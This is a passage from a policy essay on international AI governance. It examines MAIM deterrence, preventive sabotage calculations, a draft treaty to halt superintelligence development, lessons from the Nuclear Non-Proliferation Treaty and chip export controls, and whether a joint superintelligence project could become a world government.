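- The state making the threat can detect when someone crosses the limit.
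- It can communicate the limit clearly.
- It has a believable ability to carry out the threat.
- It has a believable will to do so.
- The threatened harm outweighs what the other state hopes to gain.
- The other state takes costs and benefits into account.

Abecassis thinks MAIM's main weakness is that it lacks a clear limit that rivals can monitor. AI already helps with AI research, and its share of the work can grow gradually, with no obvious point when people stop doing it. The limit also comes very late, because once AI systems are doing all the research, a rival may have only days or weeks to respond.

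Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from full automation to superintelligence at months or years. They also argue that a threat can work without an exact limit. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has shut down the American power grid to find out where that limit is.

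The power-grid comparison supports vague limits only up to a point. Both governments know when one has shut down the other's grid, but a laboratory that automates its research bit by bit may not know when its rival has begun to see it as a threat. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument also requires an intelligence explosion fast enough to turn a lead of a few months into dominance but slow enough for foreign spies to notice it and for their government to act.

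Abecassis would move the limit back to chip factories and large clusters, which other countries can see more easily. Governments would then have to stop work that is still far from superintelligence and give up its benefits. His proposal is close to a halt enforced by threats. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that better inspections could support earlier limits. The two sides therefore disagree less on this point than their titles suggest.

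### Would the threat deter anyone?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state threatened with sabotage may as well continue its project. Giving in would end the project, while ignoring the threat would end it only if the sabotage worked.

Suppose a project costs 10 and success would be worth 100 to the government behind it. If sabotage would stop the project half the time and do no other harm, the government can expect to gain 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 by continuing. To deter it by sabotage alone, the rival would need at least a 90% chance of stopping the project. If the rival can stop it only half the time, it must also threaten to inflict further harm worth more than 80 whenever the sabotage succeeds.

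Abecassis reaches the same conclusion without numbers. He doubts that sabotage could reliably stop a large AI programme, because developers could restart from saved earlier versions of their models. Even the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects but only slowed them down. Deterring a determined state might therefore require threatening its economy or armed forces, which would be much more likely to start a war.

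Hendrycks and Khoja think modern AI is easier to disrupt than this suggests. The best chips have fragile supply chains, security at most laboratories is lax, and the largest data centres produce too much heat to move easily underground. They also say MAIM can be useful without stopping a project. Repeated sabotage would slow it and force the government to spend money on protection, and threats aimed at the riskiest methods could steer developers towards safer ones.

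The claim that sabotage delays AI development is more modest than the claim that it deters it. Delay is valuable if governments use it to negotiate or make AI safer, but if they use it to build better-defended data centres, the next round of sabotage will have to be more violent.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether AI sabotage can work like nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power can be fairly sure that it could retaliate and would probably know who had attacked it, whereas sabotage may fail and its victim may never find out who was responsible. They also doubt that the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage when the two are only months apart in AI development, or that governments would see the danger early enough to act.

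Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation or on knowing who carried out an attack. Sabotaging a training run sets a project back regardless of who did it, and a government that expects sabotage may decide not to start. They add that intelligence agencies will spy on rival AI projects and prepare cyberattacks whether or not their leaders have thought much about superintelligence.

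They are right that sabotage can delay a project anonymously. But they also want the early attacks to communicate "rising discomfort", and an anonymous attack communicates very little. Engineers who find a corrupted training run may blame a software bug. If Russia sabotaged an American laboratory and the Americans blamed China, they would not know that Russia was the country objecting. A state that wants its early steps to serve as warnings has to let the target know who is responsible, which increases the risk of retaliation.

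The critics Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr describe the threat as "unilateral and coercive", while Hendrycks and Khoja call it self-defence because the state seeking dominance was the first to endanger everyone else. Both descriptions can be true, since an agreement signed because of a justified threat would still be coerced. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves write that deterrence could pressure reluctant states into cooperation that benefits both sides.

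### When a preventive attack seems worthwhile

A simple calculation shows how much depends on an uncertain estimate. Suppose a government expects to lose 100 if its rival builds superintelligence, and let p be the probability that the rival succeeds if nobody stops it. An attack would certainly stop the project. It would cost 10 and carry a one-in-ten chance of a war costing 150. Attacking is the better choice when

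100 × p > 10 + 0.1 × 150,

which means when p is above 0.25. If analysts put the rival's chance of success at 0.2, the expected loss from waiting is 20 and the expected loss from attacking is 25, so the government waits. If they put it at 0.3, the expected loss from waiting rises to 30 and the government attacks. Few intelligence agencies could tell a 20% chance from a 30% chance of something that has never happened.

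Changing one assumption at a time moves the threshold a long way:

| Assumption | Probability above which an attack pays |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.25 |
| The attack stops the project only half the time | 0.50 |
| The chance of war is one in three | 0.60 |
| The rival's success would cost 500 | 0.05 |

A government that believes superintelligence would let its rival dominate the world may attack on slight evidence. The more persuasively supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) describe that danger, the less evidence a government will require before attacking. This reasoning also assumes that the government must attack now or never. It can wait for better intelligence and lose little if the rival's project is slow, but waiting looks much riskier if it expects a sudden breakthrough.

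Now add Arnold's example of the stockpiled chips. Suppose analysts first think there is a 10% chance that the rival has started a bid for superintelligence, which would succeed unless someone stopped it. They then see a large purchase of chips. They would expect to see this in 80% of real bids, but also 20% of the time when no bid exists. Their estimate should rise to

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.31.

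An attack is now worthwhile, even though seven in ten attacks made on such evidence would hit a harmless project. The rival might make a similar calculation about the attacker. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects the other to strike and so tries to strike first.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry more resilient to prevent such attacks. This fits the second row of the table, where an attack that works only half the time is worthwhile only if the rival is more than 50% likely to succeed. The strategy of Mueller, one of the three RAND critics of MAIM, directly conflicts with MAIM's advice to leave data centres vulnerable. Resilience makes a weak attack less attractive, but a frightened rival might respond with a stronger one. In *Promoting Stability on the Path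 to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, another of those critics, proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, which could also lower each government's estimate of what it would lose if the other succeeded.

### How the threat drives projects into hiding

In the attack example, a state whose project has a 30% chance of success would be safer if its rival thought the chance was 20%. Arnold therefore expects threatened states to hide their work and spread false information that makes it look less advanced.

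Deception by some states also endangers honest ones. Suppose that a project appears to have a 20% chance of success, but that 30% of projects with this appearance are really hiding a 40% chance. A rival that knows this should estimate the chance at

0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.26.

In the example, that is just enough to justify an attack. An honest state could protect itself by proving how little progress it had made, but the proof might also help an attacker.

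Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if a government openly protects its data centres and refuses inspections despite repeated warnings, its rivals will have good evidence of its intentions. This may discourage visible defences such as underground data centres, but it makes successful concealment more valuable, because a hidden project avoids both sabotage and suspicion.

Hendrycks and his co-authors hope to break this pattern by using threats to demand inspections. Abecassis thinks the argument is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten a dangerous project until it can see the project, and it needs the inspections to do that. The state could instead threaten something it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or other industries, but he notes that states have good reason to resist such blackmail.

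Spying is another way to begin, but it would help China more than the United States. Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate than American ones. Spies who check on a rival's progress can also steal its methods. If American companies improve their security to prevent theft, China will also find it harder to judge their progress.

### Violations of the draft halt agreement

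The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has a procedure for violations. A member with a complaint notifies the accused country, which has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If this does not settle the matter, the complaint goes to an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The council can order an inspection of a suspected site, and the country must let inspectors in within 24 hours. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year unless the council changed the limit.

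If the council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring or require the country to give up chips. It can also call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

The council needs consensus to order an inspection or make any other active decision. The draft does not require an accused member to abstain, so China could block an inspection of a Chinese data centre, and the United States could block a finding against an American company. The formal procedure could work against most countries but not against the two most likely to build superintelligence first.

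Scher and colleagues fill this gap by letting members act alone. Any member may take Protective Actions if it has "credible evidence" that someone is doing, or is about to do, forbidden work aimed at superintelligence. The member does not have to prove what the developer intended, because the draft presumes that any unauthorised work above its compute limits has this aim. The presumption would cover a company that secretly trained a medical model above those limits as well as a government seeking world domination.

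Under the draft, such attacks must be necessary and proportionate, and except in an emergency the attacker must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker must publicly explain what it is attacking and when it will stop, and it may not use the attack to seize territory or overthrow a government. The other members promise not to retaliate against an attack that meets these conditions. The council reviews the attack afterwards, but the United States and China could each block any finding that they had acted wrongly.

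Scher and colleagues argue that states would use force against a superintelligence project whether or not a treaty mentioned it. Writing the threat down makes it clearer and gives governments a chance to limit it. Compared with MAIM, their draft offers a more precise red line, a complaints procedure with deadlines, and a stated end to any attack. These would be improvements if governments observed them in a crisis.

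The promise not to retaliate would be the hardest to keep. A nuclear-armed government whose data centre had just been bombed would have to accept its rival's evidence, believe that the attack was over and tell its public that it was not a provocation. The precedents Scher and colleagues cite include Stuxnet, the 2025 strikes on Iran and the 1998 bombing of Iraq, all attacks on much weaker states.

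### Who decides that a violation occurred?

Sanctions under agreed rules differ from unilateral force even if they do as much damage. The accused state has accepted the rules in advance, so it knows what they forbid and how to answer a charge. Someone other than the accuser judges the evidence, and the accused state knows what it must do to end the penalty. A state that uses force unilaterally is accuser, judge and enforcer. The draft's Protective Actions fall between the two, since the members agree to the rules but a single state decides when to apply them.

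| Arrangement | Who decides that there was a violation | Who can block action beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary UN sanctions | The Security Council | Any of its five permanent members |
| Baruch Plan | UN bodies | Nobody, since there is no veto |
| Draft agreement's council | The United States and China, at first | Either of them |
| Draft agreement's Protective Actions | The state that acts | Nobody |
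| MAIM | The state that acts | Nobody |

The table shows the same problem that arose in 1946. A great power will not sign an agreement that lets others punish it by majority vote, but if it keeps a veto, it can block any punishment under the agreed procedure. Scher and colleagues would keep the veto and let members act without the council. Wallace pointed out that states could do that anyway.

The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and colleagues extend this right to attacks that prevent superintelligence, arguing that waiting might be fatal. Members could accept that reading among themselves. But if a government may treat a training run as the start of an attack, its legal justification for striking becomes its own intelligence estimate, which nobody else can check in time.

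A second assessment would reduce the risk of attacking by mistake. In the earlier example, a suspicious purchase of chips raised the probability of a real bid from 10% to 31%. Suppose an equally reliable independent body then examines different evidence. If it also finds a violation, the probability rises to 64%. If it does not, the probability falls back to 10% and an attack is no longer worthwhile. Requiring both findings would lead to fewer mistaken attacks, but enforcement would be slower and would miss 36% of real bids instead of 20%. The second assessment would also help less if both relied on the same intelligence, as they might if one great power supplied most of it.

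The time available to respond to a violation matters as much as the procedure for responding. The draft lets countries keep their chips, so Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a violator might be able to move quickly. If countries dismantled their chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to investigate, negotiate and impose sanctions before considering force. Scher and colleagues chose the looser arrangement to preserve the benefits of existing AI, but it leaves governments more dependent on quick military action.

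A state can also respond to a violation by ceasing to comply itself. In many arms agreements this is the most believable penalty, because it doesn't require attacking anyone. But under an agreement to halt superintelligence development, it would restart the race that the agreement was meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues recognise that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

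### Countries that stay out or leave

Under the draft, only members could own or operate AI chips that might contribute to superintelligence without supervision. Other countries could not obtain the chips or the equipment to make them. Members could offer security guarantees and access to approved AI infrastructure to persuade a country to join, or impose sanctions if it refused. They could also take Protective Actions against a country that had never signed, although a treaty normally binds only the states that accept it.

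A member could withdraw after giving 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it left, the remaining members could still attack it if they had credible evidence of forbidden work. Scher and colleagues included these terms because North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then built nuclear weapons. The Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, with the support of every permanent member, but the weapons programme continued.

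Withdrawing on these terms would require the United States or China to give up its most advanced computing while its main rival kept its own under monitoring. A government that had decided to leave would have little reason to comply. Scher and colleagues suggest that the two countries could prevent this by installing switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. Each would then have to trust its rival not to use the switches during an unrelated crisis, such as one over Taiwan. Smaller countries would have no switch, and they would get a seat on the council only if its members invited them.

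## How two rivals can join to coerce other states

The draft halt agreement would deny unsupervised advanced computing to countries that refused to join. Some countries would probably sign to avoid this, and their signatures would look voluntary. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber has studied this kind of choice.

Gruber argues in *Ruling the World* that a state may freely join an arrangement that leaves it worse off than before. It joins because a group of powerful states can go ahead without it and still benefit, which he calls "go-it-alone power". Once they go ahead, the state can no longer keep its earlier situation, and Gruber's *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations* describes this as the ability to remove the status quo from the set of feasible alternatives.

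Suppose a small country values its present situation at 10. Two great powers then make an agreement that leaves the country with 6 if it joins and 2 if it stays out. It does better by joining, but it still ends up 4 worse off than before the agreement.

One of Gruber's cases is the North American Free Trade Agreement. The United States and Canada signed their own trade agreement in 1988, and Mexico then risked losing investment to Canada if it stayed out. Nobody had to threaten Mexico, but its choice still counts as coerced in the sense used here, because the other two had made refusal worse. Two governments that cut off a country's chips to make it sign are more to blame, though, than two that trade with each other and leave a neighbour worse off.

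In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, Rosecrance credits Gruber with new insights into why states join international institutions but disagrees with his explanation of why they have become stronger and more numerous. For any treaty, it is useful to ask whether a member would still sign if it could return to the earlier situation.

### Why the superpowers needed willing partners

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons and bars every other member from having them. Some see it as a grand bargain, in which most countries gave up the bomb in return for civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. Others see a cartel that imposed its monopoly on everyone else. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) combine the two views. They argue that the superpowers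 had to coerce a few determined states, and could do so only because most states complied willingly.

In an illustrative case, 20 states could build a bomb. Coercing each one takes 5 units of the superpowers' resources, and together the superpowers are prepared to use 30. They can therefore coerce at most six states, so at least 14 have to comply willingly.

| Situation | States to coerce | Cost of each | Total cost | Affordable? |
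|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 states comply willingly | 4 | 5 | 20 | Yes |
| No state complies willingly | 20 | 5 | 100 | No |
| 16 comply willingly, but each superpower helps the states that the other is pressing | 4 | 10 | 40 | No |
| Six of the 16 willing states change their minds | 10 | 5 | 50 | No |

The third row shows why the superpowers have to work together. A state under American pressure can hold out much longer if Moscow sells it reactors or promises to defend it. The fourth row shows how coercion and consent support each other. In Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), a collection of reviews by historians and political scientists, Hal Brands stresses that states give up nuclear weapons more readily if they expect the great powers to stop others from getting them. If the superpowers let the four holdouts go ahead, some of the willing states may follow.

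Coe and Vaynman use the term "collusion" for cooperation between rivals to restrain third states while protecting the rivals' own position. The superpowers reached their understanding privately, sometimes disguised it, and acted at the expense of certain other states.

The United States and the Soviet Union could have pushed for a nonproliferation treaty in the 1950s, but each saw advantages in letting some of its allies have the bomb. Coe and Vaynman think France and China changed the superpowers' minds. Both countries defied their patrons as they acquired nuclear weapons, and Washington and Moscow concluded that an ally with the bomb is harder to control.

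### Asking Moscow for help against China

An American proposal to coerce China jointly with the Soviet Union failed. In January 1963 the diplomat Averell Harriman suggested to President Kennedy that the two countries could together "compel China to stop nuclear development". He thought Moscow might agree because it also wanted to keep nuclear weapons away from Germany. In April the American military chiefs studied ways to make China accept a ban on nuclear tests, from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on Chinese weapons plants, and recommended "joint US/Soviet measures" as the best means. Burr and Richelson (2001) published both documents in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*.

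The Soviets showed no interest. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, raised China with Ambassador Dobrynin over lunch in May, but Dobrynin would not discuss it, partly because of American plans to share nuclear weapons with NATO allies. At a White House meeting in June, William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, said that with Soviet help the United States could deal with China, even if that took "an accidental drop" on China's nuclear plants. The US government removed the words about an accidental drop when it first published the record, according to Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014).

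Harriman went to Moscow in July to negotiate the test ban. He had arranged to raise China with Khrushchev alone because the subject was so sensitive (State Department, *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom*). From Moscow he reported that he had pressed the subject whenever he could, "so far without anything to show for it" (Harriman, *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*). Khrushchev would not even admit that he was worried about a Chinese bomb, but American intelligence judged that Soviet leaders clearly opposed one (Hughes, *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition of a Nuclear-Weapons Capability*).

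Harriman suspected that Khrushchev preferred quieter pressure on China. A Soviet editor told Harriman that if "all 130 countries" joined the test ban, poorer countries, especially in Africa, would press China to join too. If China refused, it would be isolated in its contest with Moscow for those countries' support.

By August 1963 the United States was publicly rejecting a Chinese charge that it was colluding with the Soviet Union (The Press, *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*, 1963). If applied to the Chinese bomb, the charge would have been wrong only because Moscow had refused to act jointly with Washington. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers again preferred joint action with the Soviet Union to an unprovoked American attack, and Bundy met Dobrynin later that month. China tested its first bomb in October.

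The episode shows that two rivals can both dislike a third state's project and still fail to act together. Khrushchev was competing with China to lead the communist world, and he would have lost supporters by helping the United States attack China.

### Pressure on allies

Collusion was easier when each superpower restrained its own side. In the early 1960s the United States proposed a Multilateral Force, a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries. The Soviet Union feared any step that would bring West Germany closer to having nuclear weapons. According to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), the two superpowers settled the matter between themselves between 1964 and 1966, and the United States dropped the plan.

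West Germany then had to decide whether to sign a treaty that the superpowers had largely drafted without it. Franz Josef Strauss, a former defence minister, called the treaty a new Versailles on a cosmic scale. But West Germany relied on American troops for its defence. It signed in 1969, after a change of government, and ratified in 1975.

South Korea tried to buy a plant from France that could have extracted plutonium for a bomb. The United States threatened to stop supplying fuel and equipment for a reactor that South Korea was building, and promised to keep American troops in the country. South Korea gave up the purchase. Verdier (2008) recounts this case in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* and notes a similar one in Taiwan in 1975 and 1976.

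These cases are good evidence of American coercion but weaker evidence of joint coercion. The Soviet Union contributed mostly by not offering South Korea and Taiwan an alternative, and it may have had nothing to offer them anyway because both governments were so hostile to communism.

Allies could also threaten to build a bomb to win concessions from Washington. In a 2018 article for the Carnegie Endowment, Tristan Volpe reports that Australia, West Germany, Italy and South Korea had at various times sought more military help or firmer promises of defence, while Japan wanted Okinawa back. American policy was also inconsistent. Henry Kissinger secretly advised Japan not to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so that China would remain unsure of Japan's intentions. He reversed this advice after India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974. The United States and Canada then threatened to withhold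 nuclear technology and materials from countries that would not ratify, and within two years of the explosion Italy, Japan and South Korea had all done so.

### The suppliers' private meetings

India had used civilian technology from abroad to make its nuclear explosive, and no single supplier could stop another country from doing the same. If the United States refused to sell a plant, France or West Germany might sell one instead. In 1975 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and Canada began to meet privately in London. They agreed on a list of nuclear exports to control and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

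France had not joined the treaty, and Kissinger worked hard to bring it in. William Burr's study of the talks shows that the suppliers could agree only on the minimal terms that all of them would accept (reviewed in Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015, *Forum, No. 8*). West Germany also resisted American pressure to cancel its sale of nuclear plants to Brazil.

The club soon split. The United States, Canada and Australia controlled most of the uranium supply, while France, West Germany, Switzerland and Belgium wanted to sell plants that enriched uranium or extracted plutonium. The club did not meet for 13 years, and its list became outdated. The club revived after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors discovered how much sensitive equipment Iraq had acquired.

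Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that without a suppliers' cartel, more suppliers enter the market and compete harder for buyers. This competition helps countries get access on easy terms but makes it harder to stop the spread of weapons. Secrecy helped the suppliers settle their quarrels before buyers could exploit them, but it also kept buyers out of decisions about technology that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had promised to share.

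### How much does it take to bring in a country?

Verdier models the treaty as an offer from the nuclear powers to pairs of rival states. If only one state in a pair builds a bomb, it gains z minus the building cost c, and its rival loses z. If both build bombs, each loses c. The nuclear powers offer a reward a for joining and threaten two penalties, d for refusing to join and s for joining and then cheating. A state that cheats escapes detection with probability q.

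A state joins if the reward and the threat together outweigh what it gives up:

a + d ≥ z − c.

It keeps its word if what it risks by cheating is large enough:

a + s ≥ (z − c) / (1 − q).

Suppose that z is 10, c is 3, d is 2 and q is 0.5. The reward must be at least 5, and the reward and the penalty for cheating must add up to at least 14, so a reward of 5 requires a penalty of at least 9. If the nuclear powers raise d, the penalty for refusing, from 2 to 4, they can cut the reward to 3. Willing members therefore receive less when outsiders face a harsher threat, even if nobody carries it out. But a member with a smaller reward also has less to lose by cheating, so the penalty for cheating must rise to at least 11.

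The nuclear powers can make the same offer to everyone or bargain with states one by one. A common treaty has to give every member as much as its most reluctant member needs, while separate deals take more time and effort. Suppose five states need rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to disarm, and each negotiation takes effort equal to 2. A single treaty then requires 5 × 5 + 2 = 27 in rewards and effort, and five separate deals require 15 + 10 = 25. The total falls to 24 if a treaty covers the first two states (4 + 2 = 6) and the other three get separate deals (12 + 6 = 18). If a sixth state needs 12 but its disarmament is worth only 10 to the nuclear powers, they make it no offer and may punish it.

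In Verdier's account, Mexico and Senegal quickly signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for what it offered, South Korea needed threats and promises directed specifically at it, and India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out. He tested this account using data on how soon 157 countries ratified the treaty. In any given period, a country with a long-standing military rival was 41% less likely to ratify than a similar country without one. A defence guarantee from a superpower raised the ratification rate by 71%, except for members of the Rio Pact, the defence treaty between the United States and Latin America. From 1977 to 1991, when the nuclear suppliers were divided, countries ratified at about half the usual rate.

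These results fit the model but do not show that guarantees caused countries to ratify. Washington had made many of its promises years earlier for other reasons, and its allies may have signed because they agreed with it. According to a memo for the Stanton Foundation, the results of another statistical study of membership depend heavily on including every state in the world. The same objection applies here, since many of the 157 countries could never have built a bomb.

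Rebecca Davis Gibbons gives more weight to persuasion in *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022). She argues that countries closely tied to the American-led order joined nuclear agreements early and with little effort from Washington, while others needed high-level diplomacy, rewards or threats. Her account suggests that "willing" and "coerced" don't cover every case. A government that signs after a dozen visits from American diplomats may have changed its mind, grown tired of refusing or feared the consequences of holding out, and officials may not record which.

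### Other explanations for the treaty

The historian Leopoldo Nuti, a reviewer in the collection by Maddux and Macdonald, thinks Coe and Vaynman exaggerate the effect of French and Chinese defiance. In his view, the superpowers changed course because the Soviet Union was catching up with the United States in nuclear strength. Once each could devastate the other, both wanted to stabilise Europe, and that meant keeping the bomb from West Germany. A Soviet diplomat said at the time that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would not cause serious international tension, but a West German one would raise the danger of a third world war. Moscow did not criticise India when it exploded a nuclear device in 1974, after West Germany had signed the treaty.

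Miller (2015), in *Nuclear Dominoes, US Nonproliferation Policy, and the NPT*, identifies China's 1964 nuclear test as the turning point in US nonproliferation policy. American officials had been fairly relaxed about friendly states having nuclear weapons, but a test by a poor country in a region without them made officials fear that many others would follow. A universal rule then became more attractive than deciding case by case. Miller also describes Dane Swango's view that the superpowers mainly wanted to stop West Germany and India, and made the treaty universal to hide that aim.

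These explanations disagree more about the superpowers' motives than about their actions, and several motives could have operated together. The timing supports Nuti and Miller on one point. China was already defying Moscow in 1963, yet Khrushchev would not work with Kennedy against it, so an ally's defiance was not enough to produce collusion, at least that year.

### Was the treaty fair?

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although more than 30 have considered building them. Many of those that held back got something they wanted. In 1963 Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the Americans that Sweden could build a bomb quickly but did not want to, and that its choice would depend on what West Germany did. He hoped an agreement between the great powers would spare Sweden the decision. A country like Sweden was better off with a rule that also restrained its neighbours than with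 everyone free to arm.

The charge of inequality is also well founded. The treaty recognises the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states and calls for all others to accept inspection. Hunt's *The Nuclear Club* describes foreign leaders who feared "second- or third-class status". Indian officials later spoke of nuclear apartheid. The five promised only to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, with no deadline. The world's stock of nuclear weapons grew until the mid-1980s, when it reached about 70,000. It has since fallen to about 12,000, but none of the five has given up its arsenal.

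Even the promised help with civilian technology may have been a smaller concession than it looked. Gavin and colleagues cite Swango's finding that the United States mostly continued its existing policy, granting or refusing help as its interests required. They also mention research on how Washington used its nuclear ties with Britain to protect an American lead in centrifuges. Rules against dangerous technology could therefore serve commercial purposes too.

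Most members would probably be less safe without the treaty, which is a strong argument for having accepted it. But that doesn't mean these terms were necessary. The superpowers could have promised a timetable for disarmament and still gained a great deal, because each was protecting itself against new nuclear powers.

### Who could deny AI to other countries

Chips are AI's closest equivalent to reactor fuel. No country makes an advanced chip alone, and several of the most important suppliers are American allies or partners.

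| Input | Main source | Who could withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Designs for leading AI chips | Nvidia and other American companies | United States |
| Manufacture of advanced chips | TSMC in Taiwan | Taiwan, and the United States through rules on products made with American technology |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML in the Netherlands | Netherlands, and the United States through American parts |
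| High-speed memory | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States | South Korea and the United States |
| Refined rare earths and gallium | China | China |
| Less advanced AI chips | Huawei and other Chinese companies | China |

The United States has already organised suppliers against China. In early 2023, after months of American pressure, Japan and the Netherlands agreed to restrict exports of chip-making equipment. China has shown it can do something similar with materials. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export goods containing even small amounts of certain Chinese rare earths. It suspended the rule within weeks as part of a trade truce.

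American rules have also affected countries that are not rivals. In October 2023 the United States extended its licence requirement for AI chips to more than 40 countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 would have gone much further, letting 18 close partners buy almost freely, barring China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes, and limiting most of the rest to roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100s each by the end of 2027, with exceptions for approved companies. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, saying it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Hunt found much the same fear of second-tier status among leaders in the 1960s.

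Washington now relies more on individual deals. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips if they met security and reporting requirements. G42 had earlier agreed to remove Chinese equipment as part of a deal with Microsoft. These deals resemble the arrangement in Verdier's model, which offers special terms to countries that want more than a general rule would give them.

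Recent American measures are still aimed at China. The November limits on chips that Chinese entities rent abroad, and the defence bill's licences for remote access, would also restrict what owners in third countries can do with chips they have already bought. But the United States and China have announced no joint restriction on other countries. Their rivalry gives those countries some protection, because a government that dislikes American conditions on Nvidia's chips or distrusts Huawei can look to the other supplier.

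If the two powers agreed to deny chips to anyone who refused their rules, that alternative would disappear. The United States could withhold the best chips, cloud services and design software, and China its own chips and the materials a new manufacturer would need. As in Gruber's theory, a third state might then accept terms it would have rejected the year before, even if neither power openly threatened it.

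### What less powerful states could demand

Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would have more bargaining power than most countries had over the NPT, because a chip cartel could not work without them. They could make their help conditional on a share in decisions. But each depends on the United States for defence or trade, so Washington could pressure them one at a time.

Other countries could ask for guaranteed amounts of computing at a fair price, and for the same inspections in American and Chinese data centres as in their own. They could also insist that the United States and China accept real limits. A verified halt that stopped those two powers as well would be much less unequal than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). But a halt that let them keep models far ahead of everyone else's would repeat the NPT's main fault, unless they had to share the benefits or give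 up the lead by a fixed date.

Countries need to settle an agreement's duration and renewal terms early. Italy, West Germany and others did not want the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to last forever, and the superpowers accepted an initial term of 25 years with regular reviews. At the first review, in 1975, non-nuclear states harshly criticised the lack of progress on disarmament. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely and so lost the power to refuse renewal. An AI agreement that expired unless members renewed it would preserve that power, though a determined holdout could use it to end a useful agreement.

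Threatening to build superintelligence would help few countries, since most could not build it. Threatening to host data centres outside the rules would be more believable. Great powers might pay countries not to do this, as the United States paid some allies not to build nuclear weapons, but they might also respond with sanctions or sabotage.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Private companies lead in AI, whereas governments owned the bomb programmes that the superpowers wanted to stop. The companies can move staff abroad, rent computers there, and lobby against the cartel from inside it. Nvidia earns money from foreign sales, so an American president who denied chips to 50 countries would face opposition from one of America's most valuable companies.

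Software is much easier to copy than a bomb. Suppliers can refuse to deliver a reactor, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Control over chips can limit who trains new models and how many copies people run, but it does little to stop a government from using a model it already has.

Falling compute needs would also raise the cost of enforcement each year. In the earlier example, the superpowers could coerce at most six states with their budget of 30. If better algorithms added three unwilling states to the original four, coercing all seven would cost 35, which is over budget. Nuclear technology has also become easier to acquire, but a bomb still needs roughly as much uranium or plutonium as it did decades ago.

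The largest difference may be how many states would comply willingly. Most governments in 1968 had little use for a nuclear weapon, but almost every government wants AI for its economy, and many would see limits on AI as limits on growth. An agreement that covered only superintelligence would restrict them less, and a government that feared losing control of superintelligence might want the limit for its own safety. Supporters of international control can fairly argue that such a rule would need little coercion. Its success would then depend on persuading governments that the danger is real and on drawing a line between ordinary and dangerous AI that they could all recognise.

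Enforcement by two rivals also lasts only as long as both want it. Anderson, Bell and Tretter argue in *The End of Inhibition?* (2023) that American policy against the spread of nuclear weapons is becoming less effective after seven decades. The Quincy Institute finds that Russia and China now obstruct sanctions they once supported. If the United States and China fell out after building an AI cartel, each might start supplying the countries it had helped to restrain, and those countries would have good reason to distrust both.

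## Who would control a joint superintelligence project

Two rivals that agreed to keep superintelligence from other countries could go further and build it together. A joint project would end the race between them, but they would have to share control of a system that might become more powerful than either country.

### How a project could become a government

In *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note from the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue that the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone planning it. They assume that developers learn to make AI follow their intentions. Someone would still have to instruct the AI when its written rules are unclear or need changing, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. The board would therefore control the AGI and every later system that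 the AGI helped to build.

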